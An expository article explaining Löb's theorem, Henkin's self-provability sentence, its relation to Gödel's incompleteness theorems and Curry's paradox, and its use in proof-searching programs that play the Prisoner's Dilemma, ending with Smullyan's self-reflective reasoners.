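# Löb's theorem and self-fulfilling proofs

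## Proofs about proofs, and programs that read each other

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Roughly, if such a system proves "if statement S is provable, then S is true", then it already proves S. Martin Hugo Löb published the theorem in 1955 in answer to a question about sentences that refer to themselves. Decades later, computer scientists and game theorists applied it to programs that decide what to do by searching for proofs about one another.

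One such program comes from Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. It has two possible actions, cooperating and defecting. Before it acts, it goes through every possible proof up to some fixed length, looking for a proof that it will defect. If it finds one, it defects. If the search comes up empty, it cooperates. What does it do? (In the original, two copies of the program face each other and each searches for a proof that the other will defect. Copies act alike, so the question is the same.)

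The program's text seems consistent with either outcome. If a short enough proof of defection exists, the program finds it and defects, so the proof was correct. If none exists, the program cooperates, which is also consistent. But the program is deterministic and always halts, so only one of these can happen. For a large enough length limit, it defects. Most people who think it over expect cooperation, because a proof of defection would have to show that the program finds a proof of defection, which would have to show the same thing again, without end. That reasoning is mistaken, and explaining why takes a small amount of logic, mostly to distinguish three things that sound alike.

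### Formal systems and coded proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified exactly enough that a machine can check whether a line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A proof is a finite list of such lines, and the last line is the theorem. The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction contributes infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but a machine can still recognise them. From here on, S stands for PA or an extension of it, and ⊢ φ means that S proves the sentence φ. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, which makes it useless.

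PA's sentences are about numbers. Kurt Gödel gave every expression of the language a code number so that some sentences could also be about proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through a simple version. The symbol 0 gets the number 1, the mark ′ for "the next number after" gets 2, and the equals sign gets 5. The code for a string of symbols is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The formula 0 = 0 is the sequence 1, 5, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number breaks into primes in only one way, so decoding is also mechanical. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2, or 0′, PA's name for the number one.

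A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a code number too. Whether the number *n* codes a valid proof of the formula with code *m* is therefore a question about two numbers, and we can answer it by calculation, much as we can check whether *n* is divisible by *m*. A formula of arithmetic expresses this relation. If *m* is the code of φ, putting "there is a number *n* such that" in front of that formula gives the sentence □φ, which expresses in arithmetic that S has a proof of φ.

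The claims φ, ⊢ φ and □φ are distinct. Let φ be 0 = 0. That φ is true is a fact about zero. That S proves φ, written ⊢ φ, is a fact about S, stated from outside S. The sentence □φ belongs to S's own language, and on its face it means that some number stands in a certain complicated relation to 2430. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, PA can use □φ in a proof, while "PA proves φ" is our assertion that a proof exists.

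A true sentence may have no proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and for each of these, either the sentence or its negation is true but unproved. A badly chosen system may also prove falsehoods. Logicians call a system sound if everything it proves is true. PA is sound because its axioms hold of the ordinary whole numbers and its rules preserve truth, but soundness is again something we assert about a system from outside it. The sentence □φ is true exactly when ⊢ φ. Whether S can *prove* □φ is a separate question, and the distinction matters throughout what follows.

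### What S proves about its own proofs

In the same paper as his theorem, Löb isolated three properties of □ that do nearly all the work. They replaced a much more cumbersome set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. A sentence that S proves is one that S also proves to be provable.
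- **D2.** ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Provability passes through implication.
- **D3.** ⊢ □φ → □□φ. S proves, about itself and for each φ, the fact that D1 states from outside.

D1 holds because any proof of φ has a specific code number. S can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ, and therefore that some number does. D2 reflects modus ponens, since a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ is a proof of ψ. D3 takes the most work to establish because it requires carrying out the whole argument for D1 inside S.

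D1 applies only when S proves φ. It differs from the implication φ → □φ ("if φ is true then φ is provable"), which S does not prove in general and which is false when φ is true but unprovable. D3 is an implication, but its premise is that φ is provable, not just that φ is true.

The conditions also depend on expressing provability in the standard way. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial alternative that counts a proof of φ only if no proof with a smaller code number refutes φ. For a consistent system, this picks out the same provable sentences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, S can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense, which would be impossible if Rosser's version met the derivability conditions. Here □ always stands for the standard formula.

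### Sentences that refer to themselves

The remaining tool is a way of making a sentence about itself without a word like "this". English has a version of the trick, which goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine:

> "contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation" contains eighteen words when preceded by its own quotation.

The sentence describes the result of writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. That result is the sentence itself, which has eighteen words, so the sentence is true.

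In arithmetic, code numbers do the job of quotation marks. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. The construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* sets out in full, runs parallel to the English sentence. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has property A". Substitution is a mechanical operation on symbols, so arithmetic can express B(x), and B(x) has a code number of its own; call it *k*. Now put *k* into B(x) and let D be the result, B(*k*). D attributes property A to the sentence that results from putting *k* into formula number *k*. Formula number *k* is B(x), so that sentence is B(*k*), which is D.

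Choosing "is not provable in S" for A gives a sentence that S proves equivalent to its own unprovability. Gödel used this sentence for his incompleteness theorem. In this subject, a fixed point is any sentence that S proves equivalent to a claim about that sentence's own provability. People often read Gödel's sentence as "I am not provable", which is handy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on that reading. The lemma shows only that the two sides have the same truth value and that S can prove this, not that they are the same sentence or have the same meaning. The later arguments need only this equivalence.

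### Löb's theorem

For any sentence φ:

**if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.**

The converse holds trivially, because if S proves φ, it also proves every conditional with φ as its conclusion, including □φ → φ. So S proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ. The proof of Löb's theorem combines the derivability conditions with a suitably chosen fixed point.

If a system S is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ. If S proves φ, then φ is true and the implication holds; if S does not prove φ, the "if" part is false and the implication holds by default. Take an unsettled conjecture about whole numbers. Someone who trusts PA will accept that *if* PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. Accepting this requires no knowledge of the conjecture and seems to make no progress toward settling it. Yet by Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it also proves the conjecture, which is surprising because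 PA proves so much else about its own proofs. Deriving the implication from PA's axioms would therefore show that the conjecture is a theorem of PA.

The hypothesis is therefore far stronger than it sounds. Levine stresses that it concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about PA from outside. Because we are confident that S is sound, we accept every instance of □φ → φ, but S can prove almost none of them.

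Löb's theorem can also be used as a tool for proving statements. Call φ a self-fulfilling statement if ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, every self-fulfilling statement is provable. This also seems odd at first, because the implication takes us from a proof of φ to φ but doesn't give us a proof of φ to start from. The tool would rarely be useful in ordinary mathematics, where we have no independent reason to think that a proof of some claim about primes would *make* the claim true. But suppose a program is written to perform an action if it finds a proof that it will perform that action, and let φ be the statement that it will. Then we can prove □φ → φ in S by working through the program's instructions, without assuming that S is sound.

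### Programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma

The actions "cooperate" and "defect" come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook model of a failure to cooperate. Each of two players chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect). With the payoffs that Critch and colleagues use, and the row player's payoff written first, the game is:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
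| **Plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is always better by one point. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet only once and neither can reward or punish the other later.

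The argument for defection compares a player's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. That is reasonable when neither can see how the other decides. Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it acts. Each program's action may then depend on how the other is written, so neither player can hold the other's action fixed when comparing its own options. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004. In his version, the programs' designers play a game in which each chooses a program to submit.

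Even very simple programs can avoid mutual defection. Levine describes CliqueBot, which cooperates exactly when its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate and collect 2 each. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But because it compares only source code, an extra blank line in the opponent's code makes it defect, even if the opponent always behaves exactly as CliqueBot does.

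A better program would respond to what its opponent *does*. Running the opponent's code to find out is risky, because if the opponent does the same, the two programs will simulate each other forever. Critch and colleagues instead have their programs search for proofs about the opponent. PA and its extensions can describe any computation, so the two programs need not share a programming language. The search is crude. It generates every string of at most *k* characters in alphabetical order, where *k* is the program's budget, and checks whether any of them is a valid proof of a given statement, such as "the opponent defects against me". If it finds a proof, it reports success. If it runs out of strings, the program takes a default action.

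For searches of this kind, we write □<sub>k</sub>φ for the arithmetical sentence expressing that S has a proof of φ of at most *k* symbols. There are only finitely many strings of that length, so for any particular *k*, S can settle □<sub>k</sub>φ by a long but finite calculation. With □φ, no finite amount of searching can establish that there is no proof. A failed search within a length limit is weak evidence about φ, because it rules out only short proofs, and φ may still be true or even provable.

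The program from the opening puzzle is called CUPOD(*k*), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and it cooperates by default. Its result against DefectBot, a program that ignores its input and always defects, depends on its proof budget. Anyone who reads DefectBot's one line of code can see that it defects, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0 while DefectBot gets 3. A proof fits easily into a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues estimate at about 200,000 pages, so CUPOD(10⁹) finds one and defects, and both programs get 1.

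Against a copy of itself there is no such obvious fact to prove. Let φ be the sentence "CUPOD(*k*) defects against CUPOD(*k*)". The program defects if it finds a proof of φ within its budget, and in no other case. S can verify this from the source code, which gives

⊢ φ ↔ □<sub>k</sub>φ.

Apart from the length limit, the statement that the program defects is the simplest kind of fixed point, a sentence that S proves equivalent to its own provability.

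## The sentence that says "I am provable", and the proof of Löb's theorem

Logicians had met CUPOD's fixed point, without the length limit, half a century before anyone wrote such programs. In February 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin sent a short question to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In any standard formal system adequate for arithmetic, he observed, one can construct a formula with code number *q* which expresses that the formula with code number *q* is provable. Is this formula provable, or is it independent, meaning that the system neither proves nor refutes it? If we call the sentence H, then

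⊢ H ↔ □H.

The philosopher Volker Halbach and the logician Albert Visser note in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014) that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained everything needed to ask this question, but nobody asked it until 21 years later.

Gödel's sentence G is the opposite case, with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If S proves G, then it proves □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so S is inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, so ¬□G is true and G is too.

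The same approach does not settle whether S proves H. If S proves H, then S also proves □H, which agrees with H. If S does not prove H, then □H is false, so H is false, and a sound system should have no proof of it. This reasoning finds no contradiction in either case. In this respect H resembles the truth-teller, the English sentence "this sentence is true", which can be supposed true or false without contradiction. Nothing else determines whether the truth-teller is true. H is different because either some finite list of lines obeys S's rules and ends in H, or no such list exists. Henkin's question therefore has an answer, even though the definition of H does not reveal it.

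Henkin did not offer "refutable" as a third possibility. Halbach and Visser think he probably saw that it could not happen. If S refuted H, S would prove ¬□H, and so would prove that some sentence has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so S would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if S is consistent.

It was not obvious in 1952 that the question had a single answer. Different codings, formulas for provability and methods of self-reference produce different sentences, and some of these might be provable while others are not. The answer does vary in this way for a formal analogue of the truth-teller. Arithmetic cannot express truth for all of its own sentences, but it can for sentences of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a mechanically checkable property". A sentence can attribute this restricted kind of truth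 to itself, and according to Halbach and Visser, whether it is provable, refutable or independent depends on the coding and the method of self-reference.

### Kreisel's answer: it depends

Georg Kreisel replied to Henkin in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Under his proposed criterion, a formula P(x) expresses provability in S if, for every number *a*, S proves P(*a*) exactly when S proves the formula with code number *a*. He gave two formulas that meet this criterion and lead to opposite answers. Henkin suggested simpler examples, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes. The refutable one goes as follows.

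Write Prov(x) for the standard formula, so that □φ is short for Prov(⌜φ⌝).

1. Using the self-reference trick, find an expression *t* that names a number by describing a calculation, such that the value of *t* is the code number of the sentence "*t* ≠ *t*, and Prov(*t*)". Call this sentence K.
2. Define a new formula P(x) as "x ≠ *t*, and Prov(x)".
3. Put *t* in for x. The result, P(*t*), is K itself, symbol for symbol. So K has the code number *t* and attributes P to the sentence with code number *t*, which is what Henkin's description asks for.
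4. S refutes *t* ≠ *t*, so S refutes K.

P meets Kreisel's criterion. For any sentence other than K, S can prove the clause x ≠ *t*, so P behaves just like Prov. S is consistent and refutes K, so it proves neither K nor P(*t*), which is K itself. The provable example uses the formula "x = *t*, or Prov(x)" instead, with *t* chosen to match. The resulting sentence is "*t* = *t*, or Prov(*t*)", which S proves at once.

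Both examples look like cheating, and Henkin objected to them in a 1954 review. He wrote that the second formula expresses that a sentence is provable *or has a certain code number*. That differs from saying the sentence is provable, even though the two claims are true of exactly the same sentences. The standard formula expresses provability directly, and Kreisel's methods gave no hint of whether the sentence that says "I am provable" is provable when built from that formula.

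Halbach and Visser add a complaint, which they credit to Craig Smoryński, that Kreisel tailored the provability formula to the self-referential sentence instead of building the sentence from a given formula. The usual diagonal construction, applied to P, gives a different sentence, which S proves. This does not quite refute Kreisel's claim, because even the usual construction gives a refutable sentence for some other contrived formulas. As Halbach and Visser explain in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, the behaviour of such sentences can depend on the coding, the formula and how one obtains the fixed point.

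In more technical terms, the problem with P is that it violates D2. S proves 0 = 1 → K, because a refutable premise implies anything. If D2 held for P, S could infer that if P holds of "0 = 1", then P holds of K. But S refutes K, which is the claim that P holds of K. S would therefore prove that P does not hold of "0 = 1", meaning that 0 = 1 has no proof, and so S would again prove its own consistency.

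### Löb's proof

Löb presented his solution at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed properties of the standard provability formula, including the three derivability conditions, and showed that they are enough to make Henkin's sentence provable. He didn't try to say exactly which formulas express provability, which made his task easier than Kreisel's. Kreisel's counterexamples worked only if every formula that met his criterion was a fair rendering of provability. Löb needed only the converse, that every fair rendering meets his conditions, so it doesn't matter that some other formulas meet them too, such as x = x, which holds of everything.

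The first version of Löb's paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A referee pointed out that the method proves a more general statement, which we now call Löb's theorem. Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been the referee, and Henkin said yes.

Let φ be any sentence such that ⊢ □φ → φ. We want to show ⊢ φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code number x is provable, then φ". This gives a sentence Ψ which S proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". The whole proof then takes eleven lines:

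1. ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the hypothesis: if φ has a proof, then φ.
2. ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). This is the fixed point, from the diagonal lemma.
3. ⊢ □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)). By D1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 2. S proves that this half has a proof.
4. ⊢ □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ). By D2 from line 3. If Ψ has a proof, then so does the conditional "if Ψ is provable, then φ".
5. ⊢ □(□Ψ → φ) → (□□Ψ → □φ). By D2 again. If that conditional has a proof, and its "if" part also has a proof, then φ has a proof.
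6. ⊢ □Ψ → □□Ψ. By D3. If Ψ has a proof, then the statement that Ψ is provable has a proof.
7. ⊢ □Ψ → □φ. By ordinary logic from lines 4, 5 and 6. If Ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof.
8. ⊢ □Ψ → φ. From lines 7 and 1. If Ψ has a proof, then φ.
9. ⊢ Ψ. From line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2, because line 8 is exactly what Ψ is equivalent to.
10. ⊢ □Ψ. By D1 from line 9. S proves that Ψ has a proof.
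11. ⊢ φ. From lines 8 and 10.

Lines 3 to 7 give a simple way to turn a proof of Ψ into a proof of φ. Suppose we have a proof of Ψ. By the fixed point, we can extend it to a proof of "if Ψ is provable, then φ". We can also check the original proof line by line and write out that check as a proof of "Ψ is provable". Combining the two gives a proof of φ. Löb first gives this argument from outside S, and then observes that S can carry it out too, which is line 7.

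The recipe works for every φ, including false ones, because lines 2 to 7 don't use the hypothesis. If φ is 0 = 1, then "if Ψ is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "Ψ is not provable", so Ψ is a Gödel sentence. Line 7 becomes "if Ψ has a proof, then 0 = 1 has a proof", which is the familiar fact that if S proves its Gödel sentence, S is inconsistent. The argument uses the hypothesis only at line 8, to get from "φ has a proof" to φ, and without it would end at line 7.

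### Why the proof is not circular

A proof of Löb's theorem appears to face the same kind of regress that seemed to rule out a proof that CUPOD defects. It looks as though we can use the hypothesis □φ → φ only if we already have □φ, and can get □φ only by proving φ.

The eleven-line proof never does this. φ appears only inside conditionals until the last line, and □φ appears only inside conditionals throughout. The proof first establishes Ψ, at line 9, using only the hypothesis, the fixed point and the derivability conditions. We then have a finite proof of Ψ, so D1 allows us to assert □Ψ at line 10. This is the only step that needs a sentence to be provable, and we have already proved that sentence. φ then follows from □Ψ by line 8.

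It may still seem suspicious that Ψ should come out so cheaply. But Ψ is really the hypothesis in disguise. By line 2, φ implies Ψ, so by D1 and D2, if φ is provable, Ψ is provable. Line 7 gives the converse. Hence S proves that □Ψ and □φ are equivalent, and we can swap one for the other in line 2:

⊢ Ψ ↔ (□φ → φ).

So S proves Ψ exactly when S proves □φ → φ, which is what we assumed at the start. All the work of the theorem goes into extracting φ from that assumption. (There are also proofs that dispense with Ψ altogether.)

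### The answer to Henkin's question

Löb's theorem applies directly to Henkin's sentence H, which is equivalent to its own provability. Since ⊢ H ↔ □H, we have ⊢ □H → H, and so ⊢ H by Löb's theorem. H is provable, and therefore true, so it is a self-fulfilling statement. The argument uses only the direction □H → H of the equivalence, not H → □H.

The argument also doesn't depend on how we constructed H. Every sentence that S proves equivalent to its own provability is a theorem, so S proves all of them equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. This is why the answer is so much more stable than Kreisel expected. As long as the provability formula meets the derivability conditions, the choice of coding and the method of self-reference make no difference. Henkin presumably wasn't interested in trivial solutions such as 0 = 0, which S proves equivalent to its own provability simply because S proves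 both sides of the equivalence, but S also proves the interesting solutions equivalent to the trivial ones.

Similarly, all the sentences that S proves equivalent to their own *un*provability, such as Gödel's sentence, are equivalent to the statement that S is consistent, which contains no self-reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If an equation is built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives, and the unknown sentence occurs only inside □, then the equation has a solution that does not refer to itself, and S proves all of its solutions equivalent. For example, the equation for Ψ has the solution □φ → φ.

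Löb's theorem can even be applied to itself. S can prove not only individual conclusions of the theorem but also the theorem's own content, for each φ:

⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

One way to show this is to repeat the eleven lines inside S, but Halbach and Visser give a quicker proof. Call the displayed sentence χ. To use Löb's theorem we need ⊢ □χ → χ, so suppose □χ and the "if" part of χ, namely □(□φ → φ). By D3, this "if" part is itself provable. Since χ is also provable, its "then" part is provable by D2, which gives □□φ. We also supposed that □φ → φ is provable, so □φ follows from □□φ by D2. This is the "then" part of χ, so ⊢ □χ → χ, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ χ. The formal version of the theorem is therefore a self-fulfilling statement too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic (the logic of operators such as "necessarily") in a 1963 paper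 by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, unrelated to arithmetic.

### Curry's paradox

The proof resembles a well-known piece of bad reasoning. Consider the sentence C:

> If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists.

Suppose C is true. Then, as C states, if C is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing that C is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. We have now shown, without assuming that C is true, that *if* C is true, Santa Claus exists. This is exactly what C states, so C is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

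The argument works as well for any other conclusion. Philosophers call it Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. The version about truth appeared in 1955, in a paper by Peter Geach and at the end of Löb's, where Löb credits it to the referee and remarks that it does not use the word "not". Being careful about negation might avoid the more famous liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), which depends on negation, but it wouldn't avoid Curry's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry’s Paradox* quote Johan van Benthem on the "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel. Gödel turned a paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, whereas Löb's theorem about provability came first and led to the paradox about truth.

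Comparing the two arguments helps show why one proves a theorem and the other leads to a paradox, even though they are so alike. Arithmetic has no sentences about Santa Claus, so the provability version uses 0 = 1 in place of "Santa Claus exists".

| | Truth | Provability |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | C ↔ (if C is true, Santa Claus exists) | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → 0 = 1) |
| Suppose | C is true | □Ψ |
| Then | If C is true, Santa Claus exists | □(□Ψ → 0 = 1) |
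| So | Santa Claus exists | □(0 = 1) |
| Dropping the supposition | If C is true, Santa Claus exists | □Ψ → □(0 = 1) |
| Which amounts to | C | Not Ψ, so the argument stops |

The columns diverge in the third row. If we suppose that C is true, C follows from what "true" means, but supposing that Ψ is provable lets S infer only that various consequences of Ψ are provable, not Ψ itself. Every later step is inside a □, and the argument ends with "0 = 1 is provable" where the paradox had "Santa Claus exists". To remove the last □, S would have to prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Löb's theorem assumes that S proves the corresponding implication for φ, but no consistent S can prove it for a falsehood like 0 = 1.

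The argument for truth fails inside arithmetic at its first step, because the diagonal lemma needs a *formula* to work on. S has a formula for "is provable in S", so Ψ exists. Suppose S also had a formula for "is true", and proved that it holds of each sentence exactly when that sentence holds. Then C would exist too, with 0 = 1 in place of Santa Claus, and the left-hand column would be a valid proof in S that 0 = 1. So a consistent S has no such formula. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Curry's argument is one way to see why.

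This doesn't resolve the paradox for English, which has the words "is true" and where nothing seems to stop us from writing C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) sorts the responses into two groups. Some keep classical logic and deny that, in an acceptable theory of truth, C is equivalent to the conditional it appears to be. Others accept the equivalence and give up a rule of logic. One candidate is the rule that lets an argument use a single supposition twice, since the paradox uses "C is true" once to obtain the conditional and again to satisfy its "if" part. Löb's proof uses □Ψ twice in the same way, at lines 4 and 6, but its conclusion is harmless, so we don't need to give up any rule there.

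According to Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, S can't take the step from □φ to φ for itself because □φ literally means only that *some number* codes a proof of φ. We have the ordinary numbers in mind, and an ordinary number that codes a proof codes a finite one, which we could in principle write out and check. But S's axioms also hold in structures that contain additional, "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one. In such a structure, □φ can be true because a nonstandard number meets the arithmetical condition for coding a proof, even though it corresponds to no finite list of lines, and φ itself may be false. S proves only what holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so it can't rule this out unless it proves φ outright.

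## Why a consistent system cannot assert that its own proofs are reliable

Suppose we want S to prove that whatever it proves is true. Arithmetic has no formula for truth, so no single sentence of S expresses this. The nearest substitute is a schema, called a reflection principle, that supplies □φ → φ for every sentence φ.

In the best-known instance, φ is the false sentence 0 = 1. Since S refutes 0 = 1, it proves that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that S is consistent. If S proves ¬□(0 = 1), then it also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he derived in 1931 from his sentence G, without Löb's theorem.

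Gödel's theorem shows that S cannot prove one instance of the schema. Löb's theorem extends this to every instance whose sentence S cannot prove, including instances for ordinary mathematical sentences that have nothing to do with provability.

### An unproved conjecture

Let E be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. If someone derived □E → E from PA's axioms, we could insert that derivation at line 1 of Löb's eleven-line proof and get a proof of the conjecture.

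The second incompleteness theorem helps explain why □E → E is so hard to prove, even though it sounds empty. The implication is equivalent to "if E is false, then PA has no proof of E". PA has no proof of E exactly when we can add ¬E to PA as an axiom without contradiction, and PA can prove this equivalence. So if PA proved □E → E, the system PA + ¬E would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬E would then be inconsistent, which means that PA proves E. The same argument works for any other sentence, so this is a second proof of Löb's theorem that doesn't use the sentence Ψ.

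When E is Goldbach's conjecture, the only extra assumption PA needs to prove □E → E is its own consistency. If E is false, some even number is a counterexample. PA can confirm this by a finite calculation, so PA refutes E. If PA also proved E, it would be inconsistent. PA can formalise this argument, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then □E → E".

### Adding the missing axiom

We can add the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA and call the resulting system PA+1. The new axiom is true, so PA+1 is sound. It proves PA's Gödel sentence, and it proves that *if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true*. This does not settle Goldbach's conjecture, but PA+1 can prove the same conditional for any other statement that all numbers have some property we can check by calculation, so it can show that PA's proofs of such statements are reliable.

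However, PA+1 can't prove that all of PA's proofs are reliable. Let φ be "PA is inconsistent", and suppose PA+1 proved "if PA proves φ, then φ". Since PA+1 refutes φ, it would also prove that PA does not prove φ. But if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, we can add "PA is consistent" to PA without causing a contradiction, and the resulting system is PA+1. PA+1 would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA+1 is consistent.

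We could go further and add every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". The resulting system is still sound, and its new axioms cover everything PA proves. But the system also proves sentences that PA doesn't, and the new axioms don't cover those proofs. Löb's theorem still applies to the system's own provability. We could also add "PA+1 is consistent" to PA+1 to get PA+2, and continue in the same way. Each system in this series proves that the one below it is consistent, but none proves its own consistency.

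We could try to build a system that asserts its own reliability in one step. Let *T* be PA together with every sentence of the form "if *T* proves φ, then φ". The diagonal construction allows these axioms to refer to *T* itself. *T* then proves the whole reflection schema for its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. The axiom "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is therefore false. The corresponding sentence about PA is true, and remains true when we add it to PA, because it concerns only what the original system proves.

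### Why we can still trust PA

We can prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, but we can't formalise our proof in PA. Raymond Smullyan makes this point in *Forever Undecided* (1987), his book of puzzles about Gödel's and Löb's theorems. He is objecting to the second half of André Weil's joke that God exists because arithmetic is consistent, and the Devil exists because we cannot prove it.

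The usual proof that PA is consistent says that PA is sound, so it can't prove 0 = 1. To show that PA is sound, we argue that every line of a PA proof is true. PA cannot carry out this argument, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Set theory can define arithmetical truth, so the argument works there. But this won't reassure anyone who seriously doubts PA, since set theory assumes much more.

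A proof of PA's consistency in PA itself would be no reason to trust PA, because an inconsistent system could also prove its own consistency. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting a man because he says he is always truthful. A system's proof of its own inconsistency doesn't show that the system is inconsistent, either. By Gödel's theorem, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet it proves that it is inconsistent.

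PA comes surprisingly close to proving its own consistency. According to the lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem*, PA proves, for each sentence θ, that if θ is true then θ is consistent. We can join any finite set of PA's axioms into one sentence, so PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent. Any contradiction in PA would have to come from one of these sets, because a proof has only finitely many lines. But PA can't prove the general statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

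### Smullyan's reasoners and the cure

In *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), Smullyan carried these results over from systems that prove sentences to people who believe them. Write B*p* for "the reasoner believes *p*, now or at some later time". In the book, Smullyan's "reasoner of type 4" meets these conditions:

- He believes every tautology, and if he believes *p* and *p* → *q*, he believes *q*.
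- He believes that his beliefs work this way: for all *p* and *q*, he believes that if he believes *p* and *p* → *q*, he will believe *q*.
- If he believes *p*, he believes B*p*.
- For every *p*, he believes B*p* → BB*p*.

The last three correspond to D2, D1 and D3. Löb's proof also needs a fixed point. Smullyan gets one from an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. If a native asserts *q*, a visitor who accepts these rules believes "he is a knight if and only if *q*".

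A reasoner of type 4 is thinking of going to the island, where the mineral baths might cure his rheumatism. His doctor, whom he trusts completely, tells him that if he believes the cure will work, then it will. (The doctor doesn't say "only if".) The reasoner takes the cure, and then starts to worry. He has no evidence that it works, and no evidence that he will ever believe it does. A native tells him: "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner thinks it over:

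1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. Putting these together, I will believe that the cure will work.
2. If I believe that, the doctor says it will work. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is exactly what the native said, so he is a knight.
4. Now I believe that he is a knight, so by step 2 the cure will work.

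The native's remark corresponds to Ψ, and the doctor's to the hypothesis □φ → φ. The reasoner comes to believe in the cure whether or not the doctor is right, without learning anything about mineral water. If the doctor is right, the cure will work because the reasoner believes in it. Otherwise, it may fail.

Smullyan calls a reasoner *reflexive* if a suitable fixed point is available to him for every proposition, whether or not a native supplies it. A *conceited* reasoner believes B*p* → *p* for every *p*, and a *modest* one believes it only when he already believes *p*. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. The name is slightly misleading, because a reasoner who believes every proposition also counts as modest, and a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who is conceited does believe every proposition.

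### From proof to belief

No actual person is a reasoner of type 4. There are infinitely many tautologies, and Smullyan admits that believing them all would require something like immortality. People also fail to draw conclusions from what they believe. The introspective conditions are more plausible for beliefs we are attending to than for those we have never thought about. B*p* covers everything the reasoner will ever believe, whereas people change their minds, particularly when they notice a contradiction.

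The fixed point is also easier for people to avoid, because we can understand sentences about our own beliefs without accepting the equivalences that cause trouble. When a native tells a visitor "You will never believe that I'm a knight", Smullyan advises the visitor to stop believing the rules of the island. The fixed point is unavoidable in PA because the diagonal lemma makes it a theorem.

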